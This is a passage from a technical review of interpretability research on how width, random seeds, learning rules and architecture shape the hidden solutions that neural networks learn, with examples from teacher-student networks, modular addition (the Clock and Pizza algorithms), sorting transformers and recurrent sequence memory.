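Errors from separate groups add up. Suppose a teacher has four units and a student has two. If each student unit averages two teacher units, the total error is 2 × L(2) = 0.046. If one student unit copies a teacher unit and the other averages the remaining three, the total is L(1) + L(3) = 0 + 0.041. Copying two teacher units and ignoring the other two would give 0.667. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the best arrangement of this type is always the uneven split, in which every student unit but one copies a teacher unit exactly and the last averages the rest.

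They then trained students from 20 random starts at each size. For students with 8, 12 or 16 units, the outcome depended on K/M, the ratio of the student's width to the teacher's:

| K/M | What training reached | Which of the two has the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | One unit averages, the others copy | Averaging |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Either solution, depending on the seed | Averaging |
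| About 0.6 to 0.75 | Every unit approximately copies a different teacher unit | Averaging |
| Above about 0.75 | Every unit approximately copies a different teacher unit | Approximate copying |

Someone who knew both widths could therefore predict the type of solution, except in the second row. This includes the third row, where training consistently settles on the worse solution. Chance still determines which teacher units the student copies exactly. Students with rectified linear units reached similar arrangements, but nobody knows whether the thresholds hold for teachers with less regular weights.

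### Students as wide as the teacher

When the student has as many hidden units as the teacher (K = M), an exact copy exists, but training often fails to find it. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) showed that the success rate depends heavily on the teacher's weights. One kind of teacher had hidden units that pointed in very different directions, with half the outgoing weights positive and half negative. Another had units that pointed in similar directions, with all outgoing weights positive. Students matched the first kind more often in almost every setting. Teachers with the random weights that most theoretical work assumes fell in between.

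Student networks failed in two ways. In some, every unit was active on part of the data, but the units were arranged wrongly. For example, two student units could copy the same teacher unit and leave another uncopied. In others, a unit's switching point had moved beyond all the data, so the unit was either always off or always linear. This second fault was more common when the teacher's units were similar, while the first was relatively more common when they were dissimilar.

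Sandbrink and colleagues also tested whether the starting weights could predict the outcome. The initial overlap between student and teacher predicted both success and failures with units outside the data better than chance. It predicted the other kind of failure no better than chance.

The training procedure also had a large effect. The success rate rose when the outgoing weights learned faster and the hidden biases learned more slowly, because fewer units left the range of the data. Switching to Adam, a variant of gradient descent, didn't help.

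### Recovering the teacher from several large students

*Expand-and-Cluster* uses what happens to spare units to find the hidden units of an unknown network. A student that matches its teacher exactly must contain every teacher unit at least once, along with extra units that depend on the seed, so the units that recur in several students should be the teacher's.

The researchers first find a width at which students reach almost zero error, then train several students of that width from different starting weights. They pool the hidden units of all the students and cluster them by their incoming weights. They discard small clusters, which probably contain spare units, and clusters whose members' incoming weights point in different directions. They merge each remaining cluster into a single unit and briefly train the resulting small network.

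None of 20 students with four hidden units matched a teacher with four inputs and four hidden units. But the method recovered a network with exactly four units and an error at the limit of numerical precision from groups of students with 8, 16 or 32 units. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, it correctly recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers designed to be difficult. Seven of the 118 recovered networks had up to four units too many, and the rest had the right number.

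Martinelli and colleagues then tried teachers that they had trained to classify images. The network recovered from a teacher with 256 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, was 0.8% too large, and its incoming weights were almost parallel to the teacher's. Most of the networks recovered from the other 14 image teachers were also close to the right size, but one recovered from a teacher with rectified linear units was 92% too large. Several methods of pruning a single wide student failed to reach both the teacher's size and a low error.

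The students had a recognisable core of hidden units in common, even though they started with different weights and had more units than they needed. They learned from the teacher's numerical outputs, which reflect its particular weights, rather than from the correct labels. A network trained on the labels alone could classify the digits just as well with different hidden units, so this result doesn't mean that networks trained on the same digits normally share their hidden units.

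Even training on the teacher's outputs doesn't always recover its hidden units. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, applied the method to a teacher with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 weights and biases. With 60,000 digit images, the students' training error was only about 0.0001, but the recovered units bore little resemblance to the teacher's. On images of clothing, the students' error was about 5, so they had matched the teacher only near the training images.

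Beiser and colleagues solved this by changing the inputs. Adding noise that averaged zero didn't help, because its effects largely cancelled within each teacher unit's weighted sum. So they made one copy of each image with every pixel randomly raised, and another with every pixel randomly lowered. This produced a wider range of responses in the teacher's hidden units, and the method recovered all 512 units almost exactly. The teacher and the widths of both networks were unchanged, so the earlier students had differed from the teacher because the inputs didn't constrain them enough.

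### One unit or eight

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) showed with rectified linear units that training can distribute a feature over the hidden units in different ways even when the width, data and starting function are the same. As in a linear network, doubling a unit's outgoing weight and halving its incoming weights leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. But the incoming weights then change direction faster, because the unit's error signal is larger and short weight vectors turn more easily than long ones.

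Wang trained a student network with eight hidden units to copy a teacher with one. All eight units started with the same direction, and each contributed an eighth as much as the teacher's unit. When the balance between incoming and outgoing weights was also the same for all eight, they turned towards the teacher's direction together and kept sharing its feature equally. Wang then gave one unit a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and gave the other seven the reverse.

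In one run, the favoured unit started with an outgoing weight of about 5.66 and incoming weights of length 0.022, while the others started with an outgoing weight of 0.022 and incoming weights of length about 5.66. For the same error, the direction of the favoured unit's incoming weights therefore changed about 65,000 times as fast at first. The favoured unit copied the teacher before the others had turned noticeably, which left almost no error to turn them. Their contributions fell to zero. Both versions of the student learned to compute the teacher's function.

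The seven silent units kept incoming weights of length about 5.66, whereas the useful unit ended with a length of about 0.18. This difference would make a comparison of hidden distances misleading.

Wang proved the result for extremely unequal scales and a single teacher feature, and ordinary starting weights are much more even. But in experiments with two teacher features and eight units that started in different directions, changing only the scales changed which units learned which feature with all 20 seeds. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the imbalance over time.

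### Very wide networks

The scale of the weights matters more as a network widens. Suppose a network has K hidden units with outgoing weights of 1 or −1, and it divides the weighted sum of their responses by √K. If all units contribute equally, each unit's response must change by 1/√K to change the output by 1, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, the network can learn its task while its individual hidden units barely change, which researchers call lazy training.

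If the network divides the sum by K instead, each response must change by 1, whatever the width. The error signals for the hidden units also shrink in proportion to 1/K, so the learning rate must grow with K. The hidden units then learn features of the task even in an infinitely wide network. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) showed that both limits are possible for the same standard architecture. "Maximal update" scaling, or μP, extends the feature-learning limit to networks with many layers by setting each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width.

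Training can also fall between lazy training and feature learning. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, multiplied the last layer's weights by an extra factor and observed both kinds of training as they varied it. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that if a wide network is to train well, the only free choice is how far to move from lazy training towards feature learning. Neither extreme is always better. In Geiger and colleagues' tests, fully connected networks generally performed better with lazy training, but convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image, did not.

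*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares lazy training with feature learning in a teacher–student experiment. Multiplying the student's output by 30 made training lazy: the error fell, but the student's incoming weights hardly moved. A small multiplier produced feature learning. In the lazy case, the student's hidden units stay close to their random starting directions and don't come to match particular teacher units. The student approximates the teacher's function through many small adjustments.

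Some researchers dispute that lazy training learns no features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that vanishingly small changes in individual units can add up to a significant change in the output, and proposes a way to recover features from these changes. But an analyst who inspected the hidden units one at a time would still see little more than their starting weights.

With feature-learning scaling, width can make little difference. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that the errors of sufficiently wide networks fell along nearly the same curve on a simple image task. The distributions of total inputs to their hidden units also became consistent across widths, as did the overlaps between their responses to different images. On harder image tasks and in language models, the error curves matched only early in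 training. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) found that networks of different widths followed more similar paths when feature learning was stronger. These results concern whole layers, so they don't show that any particular unit in one network has a counterpart in another.

Width alone therefore doesn't determine the internal structure, even in the limit where theory is simplest. This also makes experiments on width harder to interpret. If an experimenter widens a layer without adjusting the starting weights and learning rate to match, each hidden unit may change less during training. That could explain part of the fall in the share of local codes that Gale and colleagues found in very wide layers. Repeating their survey with feature-learning scaling would help to test this.

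## Modular addition and sorting: different algorithms for one task

Researchers can compare a student network's hidden units with those of its teacher. For some tasks in arithmetic and computer science, they can also compare the algorithm a network learns with algorithms people already know. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and a clock starts again after 12. In general, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by p, the modulus.

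In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each input number as a vector, a list of values that training adjusts. An attention layer mixes the two vectors in proportions calculated from the vectors themselves. A layer of hidden units then processes the mixture, and the output units score each of the 59 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

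### The Clock

In many of the trained networks, the vectors for the 59 numbers lay on circles. On such a circle, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is 59, and k is a whole number that sets the distance between consecutive numbers. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30° from the next.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a trained transformer, has three steps. It first represents the inputs as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). It then adds their angles with two formulas from trigonometry:

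cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

For 10 + 3 on a clock face, with angles measured from 12, the inputs are at 300° and 90°. Their points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). The formulas give 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866 and −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is one o'clock.

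The second step multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies the vectors by mixing proportions that depend on the inputs.

### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

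To read off the answer, the network has to treat the two opposite slices as one. In a simple version, it turns the average (x, y) into two new values,

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

These approximately double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here are two pairs that both add up to one o'clock:

| | 10 + 3 | 6 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two points | (0.25, 0.07) | (−0.93, −0.25) |
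| Direction of the average | 15° | 195° |
| Distance from the centre | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Two new values | (0.18, 0.09) | (0.68, 0.35) |
| Direction of the new values | 27° | 27° |

The averages point in opposite directions, but the new values both point to 27°, and the nearest hour is one o'clock, at 30°. This method needs no multiplication. Two rectified linear units, one for z and one for −z, can compute an absolute value.

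Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The hours 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still average close to the centre, which gives a weak signal.

Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right and always failed for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A Clock network with three circles got every pair right.

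### Tests that tell them apart

The first test, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. It compares the directions of the two effects, and 100% means they always match. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so changing either has the same effect. The Clock multiplies each value from a by a value from b, so the effect of changing one input depends on the other. A typical Pizza network scored 99.4% and a typical Clock network 33.4%.

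The second test, distance irrelevance, uses the fact that the Pizza gives the answer c a score of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

For the correct answer, the second factor is 1, so the score depends only on the difference between the inputs. The test divides the variation in the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference by its variation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Zhong and colleagues prioritized this test for identifying a Pizza and used the first test mainly to rule out a Clock.

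A good fit between a network's outputs and one of the two score formulas doesn't rule out the other algorithm. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* calculated that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation even in artificial scores generated by a perfect Pizza.

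### What moved networks from one to the other

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight. They varied the attention rate from 0 (all constant) to 1 (all ordinary). Among networks with circles, the Pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them.

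The boundary moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider, so at some intermediate rates a narrow network would usually learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza. Width means the length of the vectors that pass through the network, which ranged from 32 to 512, not just the number of hidden units. The researchers suggested that widening a transformer strengthens its other layers more than its attention, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

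Starting weights also affected the result, and some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. But each run had its own randomly chosen attention rate, so these experiments show the effect of architecture more clearly than the effect of the starting weights.

Most of the networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had nearly perfect circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. Whether a network with circles used the Clock or the Pizza could often be predicted from its attention rate and width, but this doesn't apply to about two-thirds of the one-layer networks.

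### The claim that both are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm, which they called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem can also solve the clock problem of adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock. Dividing 10 by 3 leaves 1, and dividing it by 4 leaves 2. For 3, the remainders are 0 and 3. Adding the remainders for division by 3 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Adding those for division by 4 gives 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4. Each result narrows the answer to a set of candidates, called a coset. From 0 to 11, the numbers that leave 1 when divided by 3 are {1, 4, 7, 10}, and those that leave 1 when divided by 4 are {1, 5, 9}. Only 1 is in both sets, so the answer is one o'clock.

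This doesn't work when the modulus is a prime number such as 59, which has no smaller factor except 1. But a hidden unit can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Suppose a unit's response to a follows the wave cos(2π × 17a/59), which has a frequency of 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59, adding 7 to a moves the wave two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, so the unit responds similarly to 0, 7, 14 and 21. McCracken and colleagues called such a set an approximate coset. Units with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the output units combine these responses to find the answer the sets have in common.

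They also proved how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. Let n be the modulus, δ the required lead of the correct answer as a share of the highest possible score, and ρ the required probability of achieving that lead over every wrong answer. It is enough for the number of frequencies, m, to satisfy

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough for a 10% lead with 90% probability when n is 59, and nine are enough when n is 5,900. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as does the number of remainders needed for the exact theorem.

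### Evidence for the shared algorithm

McCracken and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and the two kinds of transformer that had produced the Clock and the Pizza, using one to four layers and both prime and non-prime moduli. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and a simple wave closely matched the total input to most first-layer units. In the feed-forward networks, the researchers could replace the total input to every hidden unit with a fitted wave and still get every test answer right. Fitting the later layers of the transformers required a more complicated mixture that included waves that depended directly on a + b.

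When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that produced exact cosets. But a network often learned only one of these, along with others that didn't divide the modulus. The researchers had expected the exact theorem to hold, but replaced it with the approximate version because units with the two kinds of frequency behaved alike.

In narrower layers, some hidden units also responded weakly to a second frequency, which made their waves less clean. This became rarer as the layers widened.

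Other parts of the architecture affected the number of frequencies much more. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number learned every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding either a second hidden layer or trainable input vectors reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues couldn't explain why, so the number of frequencies can be predicted from the architecture, but only on the basis of earlier experiments.

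### How much detail counts

The unification claim doesn't contradict the tests that separate the Clock from the Pizza, because it describes the networks in less detail. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two kinds of network compute their features in very different ways. They compare this to a computer program that can store its data in different forms while following the same method. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same depends on what a description includes:

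| Part of the description | Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 pairs of inputs | Same |
| Arrangement of the numbers on circles | Same |
| Using several frequencies to single out the answer | Same |
| Combining the two inputs | Multiplication in the Clock, averages and absolute values in the Pizza |
| Errors with only one circle left | The Pizza fails at certain differences between the inputs, the Clock doesn't |

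The broad description predicts how many frequencies a network will use for a new modulus. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza doesn't predict this, but the detailed description predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong. The exclusive-or experiments showed that several explanations can fit a single network, so it isn't surprising that two networks can share one explanation but not another.

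A broad description is also easier to satisfy, but the claim would still be false of a network whose hidden units didn't follow waves, or one that stored every sum separately. It's harder to say how the claim applies to the transformers without clean circles, because Zhong and colleagues looked at the input vectors, whereas McCracken's group mainly looked at the hidden units. Mixing waves of different frequencies can produce complicated curves, so the same network might fail the test for circles even though its hidden units respond in waves.

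Later researchers still use both descriptions. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, call the Clock and the Pizza mechanistically different. They also cite a follow-up in which McCracken's group argues that some of the apparent differences are only different ways of arranging weights and units to carry out the same algorithm.

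The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* show that the label "Clock" can cover different computations. They have no attention layer, yet their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than that of Zhong's Clock network, possibly because they have separate weights for the two inputs. A hidden unit with the total input cos(wa − u) + cos(wb − v) responds weakly at values of a − b that depend on u − v. If u − v varies between units, some units can respond strongly where others respond weakly, and the scores no longer depend on a − b. The outputs can then look like a Clock's even if no unit multiplies its inputs. In Zhong's networks with constant attention, by contrast, both inputs use the same vectors, so u and v are always equal.

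### Counting the units that take part

*Grokking Can Be Steered* examined how many hidden units carry out the computation when the broad algorithm stays the same. Its feed-forward networks learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the 961 possible pairs. They got all the training pairs right more than a thousand epochs (passes through the training set) before they could answer most of the others. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

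Suppose a layer has n hidden units, and aⱼ is the length of unit j's vector of outgoing weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n Σⱼ aⱼ²).

The participation ratio is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 1/n if only one unit has any outgoing weight. Multiplying it by n gives the effective neuron count, or effective count for short. For example, four units with lengths 2, 2, 0 and 0 have a participation ratio of 16/(4 × 8) = 0.5 and an effective count of 2. Lengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/(4 × 12) = 0.75 and an effective count of 3, even though all four units are in use. The effective count measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, not how many units exceed some threshold.

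The researchers varied the width and trained each network with either the ordinary learning rule or a modified one. These are the effective counts for the first hidden layer, averaged over three seeds:

| Hidden units | Ordinary rule | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 64 | 59 | 63 |
| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 1,024 | 268 | 1,018 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

Test accuracy was at least 0.96 throughout. With the ordinary rule, each doubling of the width adds fewer effective units than actual units.

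### How the modified rule works

The modification, called credit equalization, rescales the weight changes that back-propagation calculates. A hidden unit's credit is the overall size of the change to its incoming weights. Credit equalization sets every unit's credit to the layer's average without altering the direction of the change. In a layer of two units with credits of 0.9 and 0.1, both end up with 0.5.

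The ordinary way to combine Adam with weight decay is to add the decay to each gradient before Adam scales the step according to recent gradients. As a result, the size of a unit's gradient matters less than how it compares with the decay. For example, if the decay on a weight is 0.001 and the gradient is 0.01, the step mostly helps the network learn. If the gradient is only 0.0001, the decay is ten times as large, and Adam still takes a step of roughly normal size, but the step mostly shrinks the weight.

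Small differences between units can persist because a unit with small outgoing weights gets little credit, and decay then weakens it further. When the researchers randomly reassigned the credits to different units at every step, no unit stayed at a disadvantage and participation reached 0.99.

Two other controls confirmed the explanation for networks with 256 hidden units. Adjusting only the decay raised participation from 0.61 to 0.99, as credit equalization did. Adjusting the decay and the gradients together, so that their ratio stayed the same, left participation at 0.57.

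### Training or architecture?

Credit equalization could even reorganize a trained network. Under ordinary training, participation was about 0.997 when the network first got all the training pairs right, but fell to about 0.6 by the time it could answer new ones. When the researchers then switched to credit equalization, participation rose above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 0.98. The architecture, data and broad algorithm were the same before and after the switch.

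The seed made little difference to the effective count. With 256 hidden units, the count was about 154 with the ordinary rule and 254 with the modified one, and the standard deviation between seeds was only a few units under each rule. Networks trained with some other rules never learned the algorithm. For instance, when the rule kept only the sign of each gradient, the network learned the training pairs but got almost all the others wrong.

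The high counts partly reflect how the researchers measured participation. When they multiplied outgoing weights by activations, much as Sanger had, participation at a width of 256 rose from 0.34 to 0.81 instead of from 0.60 to 0.99. The rule still made a large difference, but it didn't make all units equally important.

The researchers also removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal did the least damage, and stopped just before test accuracy fell below 0.95. After ordinary training, an average of 70 units remained from a layer of 256, and 73 from a layer of 2,048. The number of units the network needed therefore hardly changed with width, although the effective count more than doubled. After credit equalization, 155 and 171 units remained, respectively.

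The learning rule also affected how quickly the networks learned a second task. After learning addition, ordinary networks took an average of 640 epochs to learn subtraction, while networks trained with equal credit took 1,540, slightly longer than networks trained from scratch. Ordinary networks had many almost unused units, and removing these units took away much of their advantage.

The ordinary rule doesn't always concentrate the computation in a small share of the units. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, participation at a width of 256 was already 0.91. Participation was also above 0.9 in a standard transformer that learned addition modulo 113, and credit equalization made no difference there. The falling share in the table therefore depends on the combination of width, task and learning rule, and can't be predicted from width alone if the optimizer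 changes.

### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the effect of the seed more directly. They trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. One layer is enough for this task, so the spare capacity was a whole layer instead of extra hidden units. Every run used the training data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

After training, the researchers removed the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, and the rest got almost every list wrong. They called the first type single-stage and the second type two-stage. With numbers from 1 to 128 and equally large starting weights in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds produced a two-stage network.

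Someone who inspected one of these networks and assumed the next was of the same type would be right about 62% of the time (0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615). A study of three networks would miss the two-stage type about 41% of the time.

Single-stage and two-stage networks both sorted lists of the training length perfectly, but only the two-stage networks reliably sorted longer ones. Single-stage networks have trouble with small gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted order, and small gaps are rare in short lists. In a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 128, the average gap is 7.6. With 64 numbers it is 2, and with all 128 every gap is 1.

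When a single-stage network chooses the next number, its attention spreads over several candidates, an average of 3.6 at the training length, and the later layers apparently pick the right one. In two-stage networks, the first attention layer usually handles small gaps, while the second matters more for large ones. At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a higher number, the second usually attended to a higher number too, but rarely to one above the first layer's choice. The effect levelled off when the forced number was far above the current one.

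Both types are broad categories. Most two-stage networks could still handle gaps of 1 without their second attention layer, but a minority couldn't, so the division of work between layers varied with the seed.

### Changing the odds

Small changes to the starting weights determined the type. Their standard deviation was originally 0.01 in both layers. All 100 networks became two-stage when it was increased to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was increased to 0.012 in the first. Gatmiry and colleagues suggested that the layer with larger starting weights develops first, and that the second layer remains unused if the first layer has already solved the task.

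Architecture and task difficulty also affected how often each type appeared. With numbers from 1 to 256, every network was two-stage when its vectors had 32 values, and none was when they had 80. The two types were about equally common at a length of around 61. Two-stage networks became more common as the range of numbers grew, from almost none for numbers up to 64 to most for numbers up to 512. Architecture was therefore enough to predict a network's type at the extremes, but predicting it near the middle would also require knowing the starting weights.

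Four-layer transformers with equally large starting weights in every layer needed the first two, the first three or all four attention layers, depending on the seed. None of the 50 networks needed only one, but 14 of the 50 did when the researchers halved the starting weights of the last three layers.

### Results on other tasks

Two related tasks show that using both layers isn't always an advantage. In the first, a network had to find the smallest number in a list that could contain repeats. Single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks performed worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. They did better on some lists with repeated numbers.

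The second task was to pay an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As with sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with longer lists of coins. But their reliance on that layer ranged from almost none to complete, so the networks didn't fall into two clear types. For both tasks, the researchers chose starting weights that would produce a mixture of solutions, so the proportions don't show how common each solution would otherwise be.

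The sorting result also depended on having one attention head per layer. A head is a part of an attention layer that mixes the vectors in its own proportions. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, the networks sorted longer lists at every width and starting scale tested, whether or not they used the second layer. Being single-stage therefore predicts failure on longer lists only for some architectures.

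## Recurrent networks: how size changes memory codes and variation between runs

A transformer can look back at every item in a list while it sorts. A recurrent network has no such access, because it receives its input one step at a time. Its hidden units feed back into themselves, so they respond to the current input together with their own previous activations:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b).

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state (the activations of all the hidden units), and W, V and b are weights and biases that stay the same at every step. The hidden state has to retain any information the network will need later. During training, back-propagation treats each step as another layer and passes error signals backwards through the steps.

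A network with more hidden units has more capacity, which it could use to store the same information in the same way but more reliably, or to store it differently.

### Storing two tokens by direction or by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes to read a sequence of tokens (symbols) and then repeat it. They found that the networks stored which token was in which position in two main ways.

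Suppose every sequence consists of two tokens, each either A or B. A direction code uses different hidden units for each position or, more generally, different directions in the space of hidden activations. A magnitude code uses the same directions for both positions but stores the second token at a smaller magnitude, here 0.4 times the first.

| Sequence | Direction code, four hidden units | Magnitude code, two hidden units |
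|---|---|---|
| AA | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.4, 0 |
| AB | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.4 |
| BA | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4, 1 |
| BB | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1.4 |

In the direction code, the first two units hold the first token and the last two hold the second, so the network can read either at any time. In the magnitude code, the larger activation identifies only the first token. To repeat AB, the network starts from (1, 0.4) and outputs A. It then subtracts A at full size, which leaves (0, 0.4), and outputs B.

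The subtraction works only if the network receives the token it has just produced, so each output becomes the next input. In longer sequences, each token's size is 0.4 times that of the one before. The later tokens can't outweigh the first, because their combined size (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on) never exceeds 0.67 times the first token's size. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network on this principle, and all five trained versions repeated their test sequences perfectly.

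The magnitude code has no separate direction for the second token. The four states lie on a straight line in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, so no single cut separates the sequences that end in A from those that end in B.

### The codes that networks of six sizes learned

The real task used random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units. These were gated recurrent networks, in which every hidden unit has an adjustable gate that controls how much of its old activation it replaces at each step.

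The researchers then changed the hidden state after the network had read a sequence and checked whether the network repeated the sequence they intended. To test for a direction code, they looked for a set of directions for each position and replaced the activations along those directions with the ones from another sequence. In the example, copying the last two activations from BA into AB gives (1, 0, 1, 0), the state for AA. A second version of the test looked for directions that store pairs of neighbouring tokens.

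To test for a magnitude code, they added the difference between the new token and the old one, scaled for its position. Changing AB to AA in the example means adding 0.4 × (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), which turns (1, 0.4) into (1.4, 0). An attempt counted as a success only if the whole output sequence was right:

| Hidden units | Sequences repeated correctly without changes | Direction test, single tokens | Direction test, pairs | Magnitude test |
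|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the magnitude test worked on the smallest networks. Networks with 256 units had separate directions for pairs of tokens, and those with 512 or more had separate directions for single tokens.

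The gates showed how the networks did this. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the hidden state at a smaller magnitude than the one before. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different positions. A unit whose gate closes after the third token keeps what it held at that point, so different units store information from different positions.

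The five runs at each size gave similar results. For instance, the pair test at 128 units had a standard deviation of only five percentage points. It would have been around 50 if about half of those networks had used a pair code and the others hadn't, so the 54% means that the test partly worked on every network.

### Was size really the cause?

Csordás and colleagues suggested that small networks have too few hidden units for a direction code. With thirty tokens and nine positions, that code needs 270 distinguishable directions, one for each token in each position, whereas a magnitude code needs only 30 directions, each used at different magnitudes.

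This makes a direction code harder to fit into a small network, but not impossible. Five on/off units can represent 32 tokens, so nine positions need 45 units. The smallest networks have 48 units, which leaves three for everything else, such as keeping track of the position. A network with 64 units has 19 left.

Networks of that size did learn direction codes when the researchers stopped feeding their outputs back in. These 64-unit networks still solved the task, but the pair test now succeeded 95% of the time and the magnitude test only 41%. The small networks therefore used a magnitude code because they had few units and received their own outputs. This code saves space when the network receives its outputs, which it needs in order to remove each token after producing it.

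Sanger's contribution analysis can show whether the spare units in one trained network are idle or share work with others. Csordás and colleagues instead changed the number of units and examined how the whole hidden state stored the sequence. Larger networks also had separate directions for different positions, so the extra units weren't simply idle or duplicating the magnitude code.

The magnitude test succeeded on large networks because it gave every hidden unit its own scale for each position, which makes it more flexible than a pure magnitude code. For example, if tokens A and B are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the scales are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first position and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second, the result is exactly the direction code in the first table. Success on this test therefore doesn't rule out a direction code. The stronger evidence for a magnitude code in small networks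 is that the direction tests failed there.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a more general version of this problem. Its most flexible tests scored nearly perfectly throughout training, whereas linear tests followed the network's performance more closely. Even the linear tests sometimes scored higher than the network on its task, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

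### A code between the two

A token's direction can also change gradually from one position to the next. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent network that repeats English words one phoneme at a time. The network had two parts, one for reading and one for repeating, with 128 hidden units each. It was the smallest network that could repeat all 30,000 training words.

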